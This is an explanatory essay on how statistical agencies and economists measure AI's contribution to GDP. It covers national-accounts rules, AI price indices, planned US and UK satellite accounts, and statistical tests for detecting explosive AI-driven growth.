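The System of National Accounts is the international standard that makes countries' GDP figures comparable. British GDP still follows the 2008 edition. According to ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, that edition counts software and research as investment but does not mention AI. The 2025 edition lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset, as Coyle and Poquiz explain.

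Listing AI separately does not change GDP, because AI software already counts as investment. Agencies only have to find out how much of their software total is AI. Recording data as an asset does raise GDP. Suppose a retailer pays staff 10 a year to collect and organise customer data that it will use for several years. The 2008 rules treat this as a running cost. Under the 2025 rules, the retailer produces an asset worth 10, or slightly more because the valuation adds a mark-up for expected profit, and GDP rises by the same amount. Agencies usually apply such revisions to earlier years too, as BEA did with software, so the change should affect the level of GDP more than its growth rate.

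Valuing assets at cost works badly when AI makes them. Coyle and Poquiz point out that AI can produce software, designs and video at almost no cost to the user. Suppose a firm's programmers used to take a year to write a program for the firm's own use, at a cost of 100 in wages. With AI they finish the same program in two months, at a total cost of 18. Recorded investment falls by 82 per cent although the firm has the same program. The recorded volume of investment stays the same only if the statistical agency's price index for in-house software also falls by 82 per cent, and agencies have never measured those prices well.

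International bodies want countries to adopt the new rules in 2029 or 2030, but each country sets its own date. The US began applying the 2008 rules to its GDP figures in 2013, and Britain did so in 2014. If AI changes the economy quickly in the next few years, statistical agencies will probably record the change under the old rules first.

### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey begin with projections of how much electricity American data centres use for AI. They know roughly how much power each type of AI chip draws and which types the data centres have installed, so they can calculate how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply each type's hours by its hourly rent.

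For example, if data centres use 140 million kilowatt-hours in a month and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the chips run for a total of 100 million hours. At a rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, the month's computing costs $250 million.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, $ billion | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Computing, equivalent to millions of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
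| Spending per unit of computing, 2023 = 100 | 100 | 78 | 60 |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate what it would cost to rent the chips already in use. This spending is partly hypothetical, since a company that uses its own chips pays no rent. Furman's figure of $840 billion a year is instead the price of new buildings and equipment.

The estimate uses the lowest contract rent found for each type of chip and applies it in every year. The fall in spending per unit therefore comes entirely from the switch to newer chips. The estimate overstates the growth in spending if rents for older chips fell during these years, and understates it if they rose.

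Korinek and McKelvey checked their American estimate against a second one based on worldwide chip sales. The second estimate shows spending growing by 291 per cent in 2024 and 166 per cent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 per cent in the American one. The two researchers consider the estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. The comparison supports the general size of the figures, but the gap for 2024 is too large to confirm the exact growth rate.

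### The AI island

Korinek and McKelvey turn spending into "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island exports AI services and imports electricity and labour. It also imports its chips and buildings, but these count as investment too, so the two entries cancel out, as in the American data centre figures. Training a model counts as investment, as in the official accounts.

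| 2025, $ billion | |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training and research | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 |
| Less labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Less data centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their computing between developing models and running them for users, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split of the $219 billion. They also assume that the companies sell AI services for 1.5 times what the computing costs, and that labour for those services costs a tenth as much as the computing.

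The total is less than 1 per cent of US GDP, and about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines. Official GDP already includes research as investment and households' subscriptions as consumption, so the total does not measure what official GDP misses. AI GDP also subtracts the wages of people who work on the island, leaving the income of chips and models, whereas the value added of an ordinary industry includes wages.

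### A price index for AI

Korinek and McKelvey need a quality-adjusted price to measure the volume of AI services. They use weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. The data group models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and list the cheapest model's price in each tier. Korinek and McKelvey compare each tier's price with its price a month earlier and average the changes. A new top tier enters the index only in its second month, so its high launch price does not look like inflation.

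The price per token at a given level of ability falls by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But models also write answers about 2.2 times longer each year. An answer that cost 35 cents last year would now cost 1 cent at the same length and quality, and 2.2 cents at the new length, a fall of 94 per cent. By comparison, the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by about 31 per cent a year in the 1990s.

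According to research on algorithms, training a model of a given ability takes about 65 per cent less computing each year. Computing also became about 22 per cent cheaper in 2024, so the estimated price of training fell by 72 per cent that year.

These prices turn growth of about 145 per cent in money into growth of 2,600 per cent in volume:

| 2024, compared with 2023 | Share of AI GDP in 2023 | Spending multiplied by | Price change | Volume multiplied by |
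|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 66% | 2.45 | −94% | 39 |
| Training and research | 44% | 2.45 | −72% | 8.8 |
| Electricity and labour, subtracted | −10% | 2.5 | roughly none | 2.5 |
| AI GDP | 100% | 2.44 | −91% | 27 |

Korinek and McKelvey combine the volumes with a chained Fisher index, the method that BEA uses for GDP. It averages growth measured at old prices and at new prices, and updates those prices at short intervals. A weighted geometric average gives nearly the same result: 39^0.66 × 8.8^0.44 ÷ 2.5^0.10 is about 27, which means growth of about 2,600 per cent. Their figure for 2025 is 2,658 per cent.

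### Testing the 2,600 per cent

The largest uncertainty is whether a better benchmark score is worth as much to buyers as the index implies. The Conversable Economist blog objects that quality adjustment is based on what companies produce and doesn't directly measure what buyers value. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and much less after that. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. If buyers valued the improvement as though prices had halved instead of falling by 94 per cent, the volume of AI services would have grown 4.9-fold in 2024 and AI GDP nearly sevenfold. That is still very fast growth, but only a quarter of the published figure.

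The index may also be wrong for narrower reasons. It follows the cheapest model in each tier, while many customers pay for more expensive models or use a powerful one for simple work. It uses the price of the text customers send to the model, although companies charge separately for the text the model writes. The calculation also combines spending estimated from chips with prices charged to customers. If competition lowered AI companies' profit margins, prices would fall without any gain in efficiency, and the estimate would count the fall as extra output.

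A bias in the opposite direction arises when a model can do something no earlier model could. There is no earlier price to compare, so the index misses the gain. This also happened with mobile phones. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that the US consumer price index for telecoms overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile service.

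The assumed split of computing between training and use has little effect on the size of AI GDP but a large effect on its growth. AI GDP in 2025 would be about $233 billion if 70 per cent of computing went to training, and about $268 billion if 30 per cent did. The volume of AI GDP would have grown about 19-fold in 2024 in the first case and 37-fold in the second, because the price of AI services falls much faster than the price of training.

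### How much could reach GDP

Businesses buy many AI services as intermediate inputs, so a law firm that receives 39 times as much AI adds nothing to GDP unless it produces more legal work or frees people and equipment for other uses. Korinek and McKelvey therefore give only an upper bound on AI's contribution to US growth, of 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which assumes that the improvement in AI passed straight into final products. Actual growth was between 2 and 3 per cent in both years.

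Even this bound depends heavily on method. AI computing cost about 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2024, and its quality-adjusted volume then grew by 2,271 per cent. That adds 7 percentage points to growth at 2024 prices but 0.7 at 2025 prices, when AI was much cheaper. The average of the two is close to the 4-point bound. Repeating the calculation in monthly steps, which suits such large changes better, gives about 1.5 points.

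Computer chips are a discouraging precedent because their quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades, but prices fell almost as fast and the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey also accept the finding, by Byrne and colleagues and by Syverson, that errors in measuring digital technology were too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. They do not argue that errors in measuring AI matter much for GDP today.

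They argue that AI's future effects may differ from those of earlier digital technology. Better chips and free internet services helped people to work or filled their leisure, so the gains could never be much larger than the human activities they supported. AI may instead replace human labour. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than the price of last year's model, and the price might fall more slowly. Growth in the volume of AI would begin to show up as growth in spending and GDP.

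This is a reasonable account of what would happen if AI could replace most workers, but a volume index can't show whether that has begun, because it grows quickly either way. Spending on AI would be a better sign, particularly if it sped up while quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey see hints of this in rising rents for computing and in companies' fast-growing use of AI programming tools. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote the paper in his academic role.

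An estimate of AI spending would be useful even if GDP never surged, because a government that wants to tax AI computing has to know how much of it there is. On these figures, a 1 per cent tax in 2025 would have raised about $2.2 billion if companies had not moved or reduced their computing in response. Korinek and McKelvey argue that a finance ministry relying on existing statistics would give too little weight to the risk that wages, its main tax base, will shrink.

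### Free chatbots

Household consumption in GDP does not include what people receive from free chatbots. Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to value it: the cost of providing the service, surveys and experiments that ask people what they would accept to give it up, and the price of the paid version.

The last method gives very high values. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures for May 2025 showing that about 384 million people used ChatGPT free each week. Valued at the standard subscription price of $20 a month, their use would be worth about $92 billion a year worldwide, while the 15.5 million subscribers paid about $3.7 billion. But most free users chose not to pay $20, so the service is probably worth less than $20 a month to them. The cost method would give a much lower figure, which would fall as computing became cheaper even if people used chatbots more.

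Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use automatically, because a chip uses electricity whether or not the customer pays. They consider this an advantage for a satellite account. Because they apply the 1.5 mark-up to free use as well, their figure of $164 billion for AI services is more than companies received.

### The American plan

*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how BEA would build a satellite account for AI. The agency would choose the relevant products in the supply and use tables, estimate how much of each is AI, and use the tables to work out which industries produced the AI and how much value added and employment that production involved.

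Suppose software publishers have sales of 500, of which 50 is from AI, and their value added is 70 per cent of sales. If BEA applied that percentage to the AI sales, it would record value added of 35. But AI companies spend heavily on computing, and if their value added is only 40 per cent of sales, the correct figure is 20.

AI's share of output is hard to measure because no product category contains only AI. Official trade data combine AI chips with others. A private data company sells figures on AI hardware and software revenue, but they may cost too much. Nvidia's annual reports are free, but its chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the reports are a poor guide to American production. An official survey covered AI research in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported some, but has not covered it consistently since. Highfill and colleagues expect new government surveys to take many years to set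 up.

The scope of the account also affects the total. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, promised in June 2026 to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. He listed data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use as parts of AI production. In Korinek and McKelvey's account, construction cancels out and electricity is subtracted, so BEA's figure will not be comparable with theirs. In late November BEA still listed the statistics as planned for 2026. It now calls the subject "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

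The joint account of growth by industry that BEA publishes with BLS doesn't show AI separately. None of its 63 industries or nine types of capital is AI, although BEA (2026) uses an AI software company as an example to explain the account. According to BEA, research added 0.24 percentage points a year to US growth in 2021–24, double its contribution in 1997–2021, and software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29 points. AI development may be part of both increases, but the account can't show how much.

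### The British plan

ONS set out its plan for a thematic account of AI on 21 September 2026. Like BEA, it will follow national accounting principles, and it has already identified several groups of products relevant to AI. The plan contains no estimate of the size of the British AI economy, and ONS says it can't yet fully isolate AI's effect. Like BEA, it names data and definitions among the obstacles, but it also lists the questions of where an AI producer is resident and who owns its assets.

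Who owns an AI model can greatly affect GDP in a country with foreign-owned laboratories. Suppose a London laboratory spends 100 developing a model for its American parent, and the model later earns fees of 40 a year. If the parent owns the model, Britain records a research export of 100 and the later fees count towards American GDP. If the British company owns it, Britain records an investment of 100 and then 40 a year of extra output. The work is the same in both cases, so a contract could move the fees from one country's GDP to the other's, as in Ireland in 2015.

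Both agencies will find it easier to measure AI production than AI use. Coyle and Poquiz calculate from two British surveys that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI in 2023 and 2024. But the surveys record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends, so a firm with one subscription counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting invoices or other transaction data on what firms buy. They also want Britain and the EU to separate software development from purchases of software copies in their investment figures, which currently combine the two.

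### Tasks, outcomes and time

Coyle and Poquiz argue that better accounts of buying and selling would still miss much of the change, because AI alters how people work. A newspaper might use AI to draft routine articles and keep a smaller team of journalists to check them. Official figures would show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining ones do a different job. Coyle and Poquiz propose adding questions to labour force surveys about people's tasks and the time they spend on them. Researchers could then see AI taking over drafting or data entry before anyone's job title changed.

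They also want statistics on outcomes, because AI can improve a service while reducing its recorded output. Suppose a clinic gives 100 consultations at 50 each, and a chatbot then handles 40 of them at 1 each with equally good advice. Recorded output falls 39 per cent, from 5,000 to 3,040. A price index that treated the chatbot's advice as the same service at a lower price would correct the error, but the statistical agency would need to know that the advice was equally good. The number of patients who received the right advice, an outcome statistic, would not fall. Recorded output recovers if the doctors use the time they save to treat other people.

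Time is the most practical of these measures. Coyle and Poquiz note that many earlier productivity gains came from doing things faster, as when steamships replaced sailing ships. Surveys and workplace records could show how long a legal contract or an insurance claim takes from start to finish. The Danish chatbot study suggests that such data would add to tax records, which showed no change in users' pay or hours even though they reported saving time.

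Time-use surveys are infrequent and lack detail, and people may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Technology companies have much better records of what people do with AI. Coyle and Poquiz propose agreements to share these records with statistics agencies in anonymous form, but the companies would have to agree, and their records would cover only their own customers.

Coyle and Poquiz also suggest an indicator that is already available, the growth of electricity output. The data arrive quickly and do not depend on a definition of AI. But they would understate AI's growth, because chips and algorithms keep improving. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI's electricity bill doubled in 2025, while computing roughly tripled and the quality-adjusted volume of AI services grew 39-fold.

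## Tests for explosive growth

Economists can also predict how a transformation would appear in the statistics, then check whether it has begun. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed a set of such tests in the 2010s, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched another in June. Both draw on growth models in which machines can do nearly all work, so output no longer depends on the number of workers and growth becomes explosive. Nordhaus sets the threshold for explosive growth at 20 per cent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets it at more than 30 per cent a year for the world economy.

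### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that whether growth becomes explosive depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 per cent more computing per hour of work, and computing takes a larger share of their costs. The economy then relies increasingly on an input that it can produce in ever larger quantities. If the elasticity is 0.8, firms use only about 9 per cent more computing per hour of work, and its share of costs falls. Better computers then matter less and less, because production still needs people.

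In Nordhaus's simulation the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

He then looked for the signs of this process in American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
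|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital falling slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
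| Rising share of information capital | Rising, led by software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from information technology | No broad acceleration in the industries that use it | Negative |

The last test addresses mismeasurement. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that bought them would appear to produce more from the same inputs.

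Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when the capital share reaches 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 at the then-recent pace. Figures since then have barely changed that date. He defines the capital share for nonfarm businesses as all income other than pay. On that definition, it rose from about 43.5 per cent in 2017 to 47.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 in the BLS figures. At that rate, about 0.4 points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2106. However, a linear projection is unreliable here because the process is supposed to be self-reinforcing.

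### Stanford's twelve indicators

Stanford kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity and the hidden gains because nobody can estimate them reliably and on time. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because theory doesn't settle whether it should rise or fall. Firms might pile up capital before it produces much, which would raise the ratio, but each machine should eventually produce far more, which would lower it.

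The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives these readings for 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | National accounts |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | National accounts |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | National accounts, with data on hours |
| Capital share of income | Strong | National accounts, partly from tax records |
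| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Input-output tables |
| Capital share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Input-output tables |
| Information equipment, share of all equipment | Mild | National accounts |
| Software, share of software and research | Mild | National accounts |
| Software and research, share of business capital | Strong | National accounts |
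| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Bond market |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Energy statistics |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Energy statistics |

Nine of the twelve depend on national accounts, and tax records enter mainly through the capital share.

The supply-chain indicators measure how close an industry is to running without people. Suppose an electronics firm sells a device for 100, pays 20 in wages, keeps 40 for its owners and spends 40 on parts. If the parts maker splits its income equally between its owners and its workers, capital receives 40 + 20 = 60, or 60 per cent of the price. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid labour at any stage. Stanford updates the tracker every month, but BEA updates its input-output tables only once a year.

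The interest rate is the quickest indicator because bond prices change daily. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. But the data centre boom could also raise interest rates by increasing demand for funds, as it does in Furman's simulation, even if AI never speeds up growth.

To set the thresholds, the Stanford team fits a straight trend with persistent fluctuations to each indicator's history up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and only the fluctuations continued, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A value in the top 5 per cent counts as strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15 per cent as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 per cent as evidence against it. Any other value is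 neutral.

Under this rule, an indicator can score "strong" just by continuing to rise as it did before ChatGPT. Stanford's notes describe both strong readings as continuations of a historical upward trend. The team chose the rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but we can learn little from either reading about what has changed since 2022.

Six of the twelve indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) are now rated mild or strong. If nothing had happened since 2010, chance alone would put two or three in those categories. Six would occur about one time in fifty if the indicators were independent, but they are not, since three of them measure the share of software or information equipment in the capital stock. Single readings also change easily. The tracker counted seven neutral and three mild readings for May, and the interest rate then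 moved from neutral to mild, although the written comment on it stayed the same. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

### How many quarters it takes to be sure

Productivity growth is the most direct of these tests, but it is very noisy. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, US nonfarm productivity grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year after the Second World War, but the annualised rate was above 5 per cent or below zero in 43 per cent of quarters. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking the New Economy* (2003) puts the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, at 3.9 percentage points.

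Suppose productivity has been growing by 1.5 per cent a year and suddenly speeds up. An economist averages growth over the quarters since the change and reports a speed-up if an average that high would occur only one time in twenty without a change. If the quarters are independent, the standard deviation of an average of *n* quarters is 3.9 ÷ √n percentage points, so the threshold is 1.5 + 1.645 × 3.9 ÷ √n per cent.

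| Quarters averaged | Alarm level | Chance of detecting a rise to 3% | Chance of detecting a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 14% | 92% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 29% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 42 | 2.5% | 80% | almost 100% |

An economist would need 42 quarters of data, or more than ten years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in growth to 3 per cent, but only two quarters for a rise to 10 per cent. The time needed falls with the square of the size of the change. Growth at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent would be clear within a single quarter.

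The calculation assumes that the noise is as large as its postwar average. If it were a third smaller, 19 quarters would be enough for the rise to 3 per cent. It also makes several assumptions that are too favourable:

- **Independent quarters.** Productivity usually falls in a recession and jumps in the recovery, so neighbouring quarters resemble each other. If the correlation between one quarter and the next were 0.2, and faded steadily after that, the economist would need 63 quarters instead of 42. A strong recovery could also trigger the two-quarter alarm by itself.
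- **No revisions.** A revision to a single year can be larger than the 1.5-point change the economist is looking for, as happened in the 1990s.
- **A known starting date.** In practice nobody knows when to start averaging. Someone who tested each successive pair of quarters for ten years would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With a stricter limit, of one false alarm in a thousand tests, the rise to 10 per cent takes four quarters to detect and the rise to 3 per cent takes 26 years.
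- **A sudden jump.** If growth instead rose by one percentage point each year, an average taken from the start of the rise would reveal it after about four and a half years, when growth had already reached 6 per cent. The J-curve, in which firms' reorganisation initially depresses measured productivity, could delay it further.

Stanford's one-year average has the same limits. With noise of this size around a level of 1.5 per cent, labour productivity growth would count as mild evidence above 3.1 per cent and strong evidence above 4.7 per cent. If growth rose permanently to 3 per cent, the measured rate would still fall below the mild threshold about half the time. A neutral reading therefore rules out explosive growth but not a repeat of the computer boom.

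### The 1970s and the 1990s

US productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts that officials published at the time. The White House Council of Economic Advisers expected long-run growth of 2.8 per cent a year in 1970, 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. The Council took about six years to accept the full size of the slowdown, and academic economists began to agree on it only in the late 1970s.

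Recognition of the speed-up after 1995 took four or five years. The table shows official forecasts of long-run productivity growth, with the growth rate for 1996 as it stood in each year's data:

| Published early in | Council of Economic Advisers | Congressional Budget Office | Recorded growth in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.2% | 1.3% | – |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1999 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
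| 2000 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The forecasters were slow largely because the data were wrong. In early 1997 the official figures showed productivity slowing, and later revisions more than tripled the growth rate for 1996. The overhaul of the accounts in late 1999, which began to count software as investment, then helped raise the forecasts. The overhaul was a weak reason to see an acceleration, because the changes in method added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in 1987–94 and only 0.2 points in 1995–98.

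Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts well. Each year, forecasters in effect moved their estimate of the trend about 11.5 per cent of the way towards the latest growth rate. If growth rose permanently from 1.5 to 3 per cent, the rule would put the trend at 2.2 per cent after five years. If it rose to 10 per cent instead, the rule would give only 5.4 per cent. Forecasters would surely abandon the rule long before then, but it suggests they would notice an AI boom well before they agreed on how large or lasting it was.

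Forecasters in both decades needed less than the ten years calculated above because they accepted less certainty and used other evidence, such as incomes and prices. Kahn and Rich tried to do this systematically, with a model that combines productivity with hourly pay and consumption per hour worked, which should all grow at the same rate in the long run. The model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth state, with trend growth of 2.9 per cent, or a low-growth state, with 1.3 per cent.

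Kahn and Rich's model would have detected the 1990s speed-up in productivity growth within two years, using only the data available at the time. In another version of the study, they put the delay at one quarter, so the estimate is sensitive to the details. Productivity data alone were not enough to establish the change.

The model did worse with the next change. From mid-2005 it signalled a possible return to low growth, because pay was growing slowly. The signal faded when the BLS revised pay upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. But productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015, the model's low rate, as the early signal had suggested.

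A similar model now gives mixed results. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability that the US economy was in a high-growth state at the end of 2025 at 57 per cent using labour productivity and 21 per cent using total factor productivity. The gap fits an economy that has bought a lot of equipment but does not yet use it much more efficiently. RAND warns that a temporary investment surge can raise labour productivity and give a misleading impression of the long-run trend. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data ending in 1997, the probabilities were also rising and higher for labour productivity, but they fell short of certainty. That is a reason for some optimism, but an investment boom that came to nothing could look the same at this stage.

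### What growth models might miss

All these tests check the predictions of a particular theory. A transformation might first appear as falling prices or a shift of income between groups, while total growth stayed ordinary.

The objection is only partly right about income, because Nordhaus and Stanford both track the capital share. But Stanford's indicator is already in the top category, so a further shift caused by AI would not change its reading. The indicator also covers only the split between capital and labour, so it might not move if firms paid experienced workers more and stopped hiring beginners, as Stanford's payroll dashboard suggests some may be doing.

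Kahn and Rich's model assumes that pay and productivity grow together in the long run, so it could also underestimate productivity growth if AI were raising output and holding down wages. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay grew by only about 0.4 per cent, while productivity grew by 2.1 per cent.

The objection is stronger for prices, because none of Stanford's indicators is a price. A growth economist could reply that falling prices transform an economy only if spending moves towards the products that become cheaper. Suppose households spend 2 per cent of GDP on legal advice, and AI cuts its price by 90 per cent. If they buy the same amount of advice, they save 1.8 per cent of GDP. That leaves 0.2 per cent, so a second 90 per cent cut saves only another 0.18 per cent, and growth returns to normal after a brief rise.

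Nordhaus used BEA data on 89 categories of consumption, going back to 1929, to test whether spending shifts toward the categories whose prices fall fastest. Those categories tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is evidence against a general shift, but he noted that a single category could in principle be enough for explosive growth if its price kept falling and it came to dominate household spending. A group of six digital categories, including telecoms and internet services, did gain share as their prices fell.

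AI might be such a category, since Korinek and McKelvey's figures show spending on AI computing rising fast while its quality-adjusted price falls. But companies do most of that spending, and part of it pays for training future models, so it does not show what households would do. Repeating Nordhaus's test for AI would require a separate consumption category for chatbot subscriptions.
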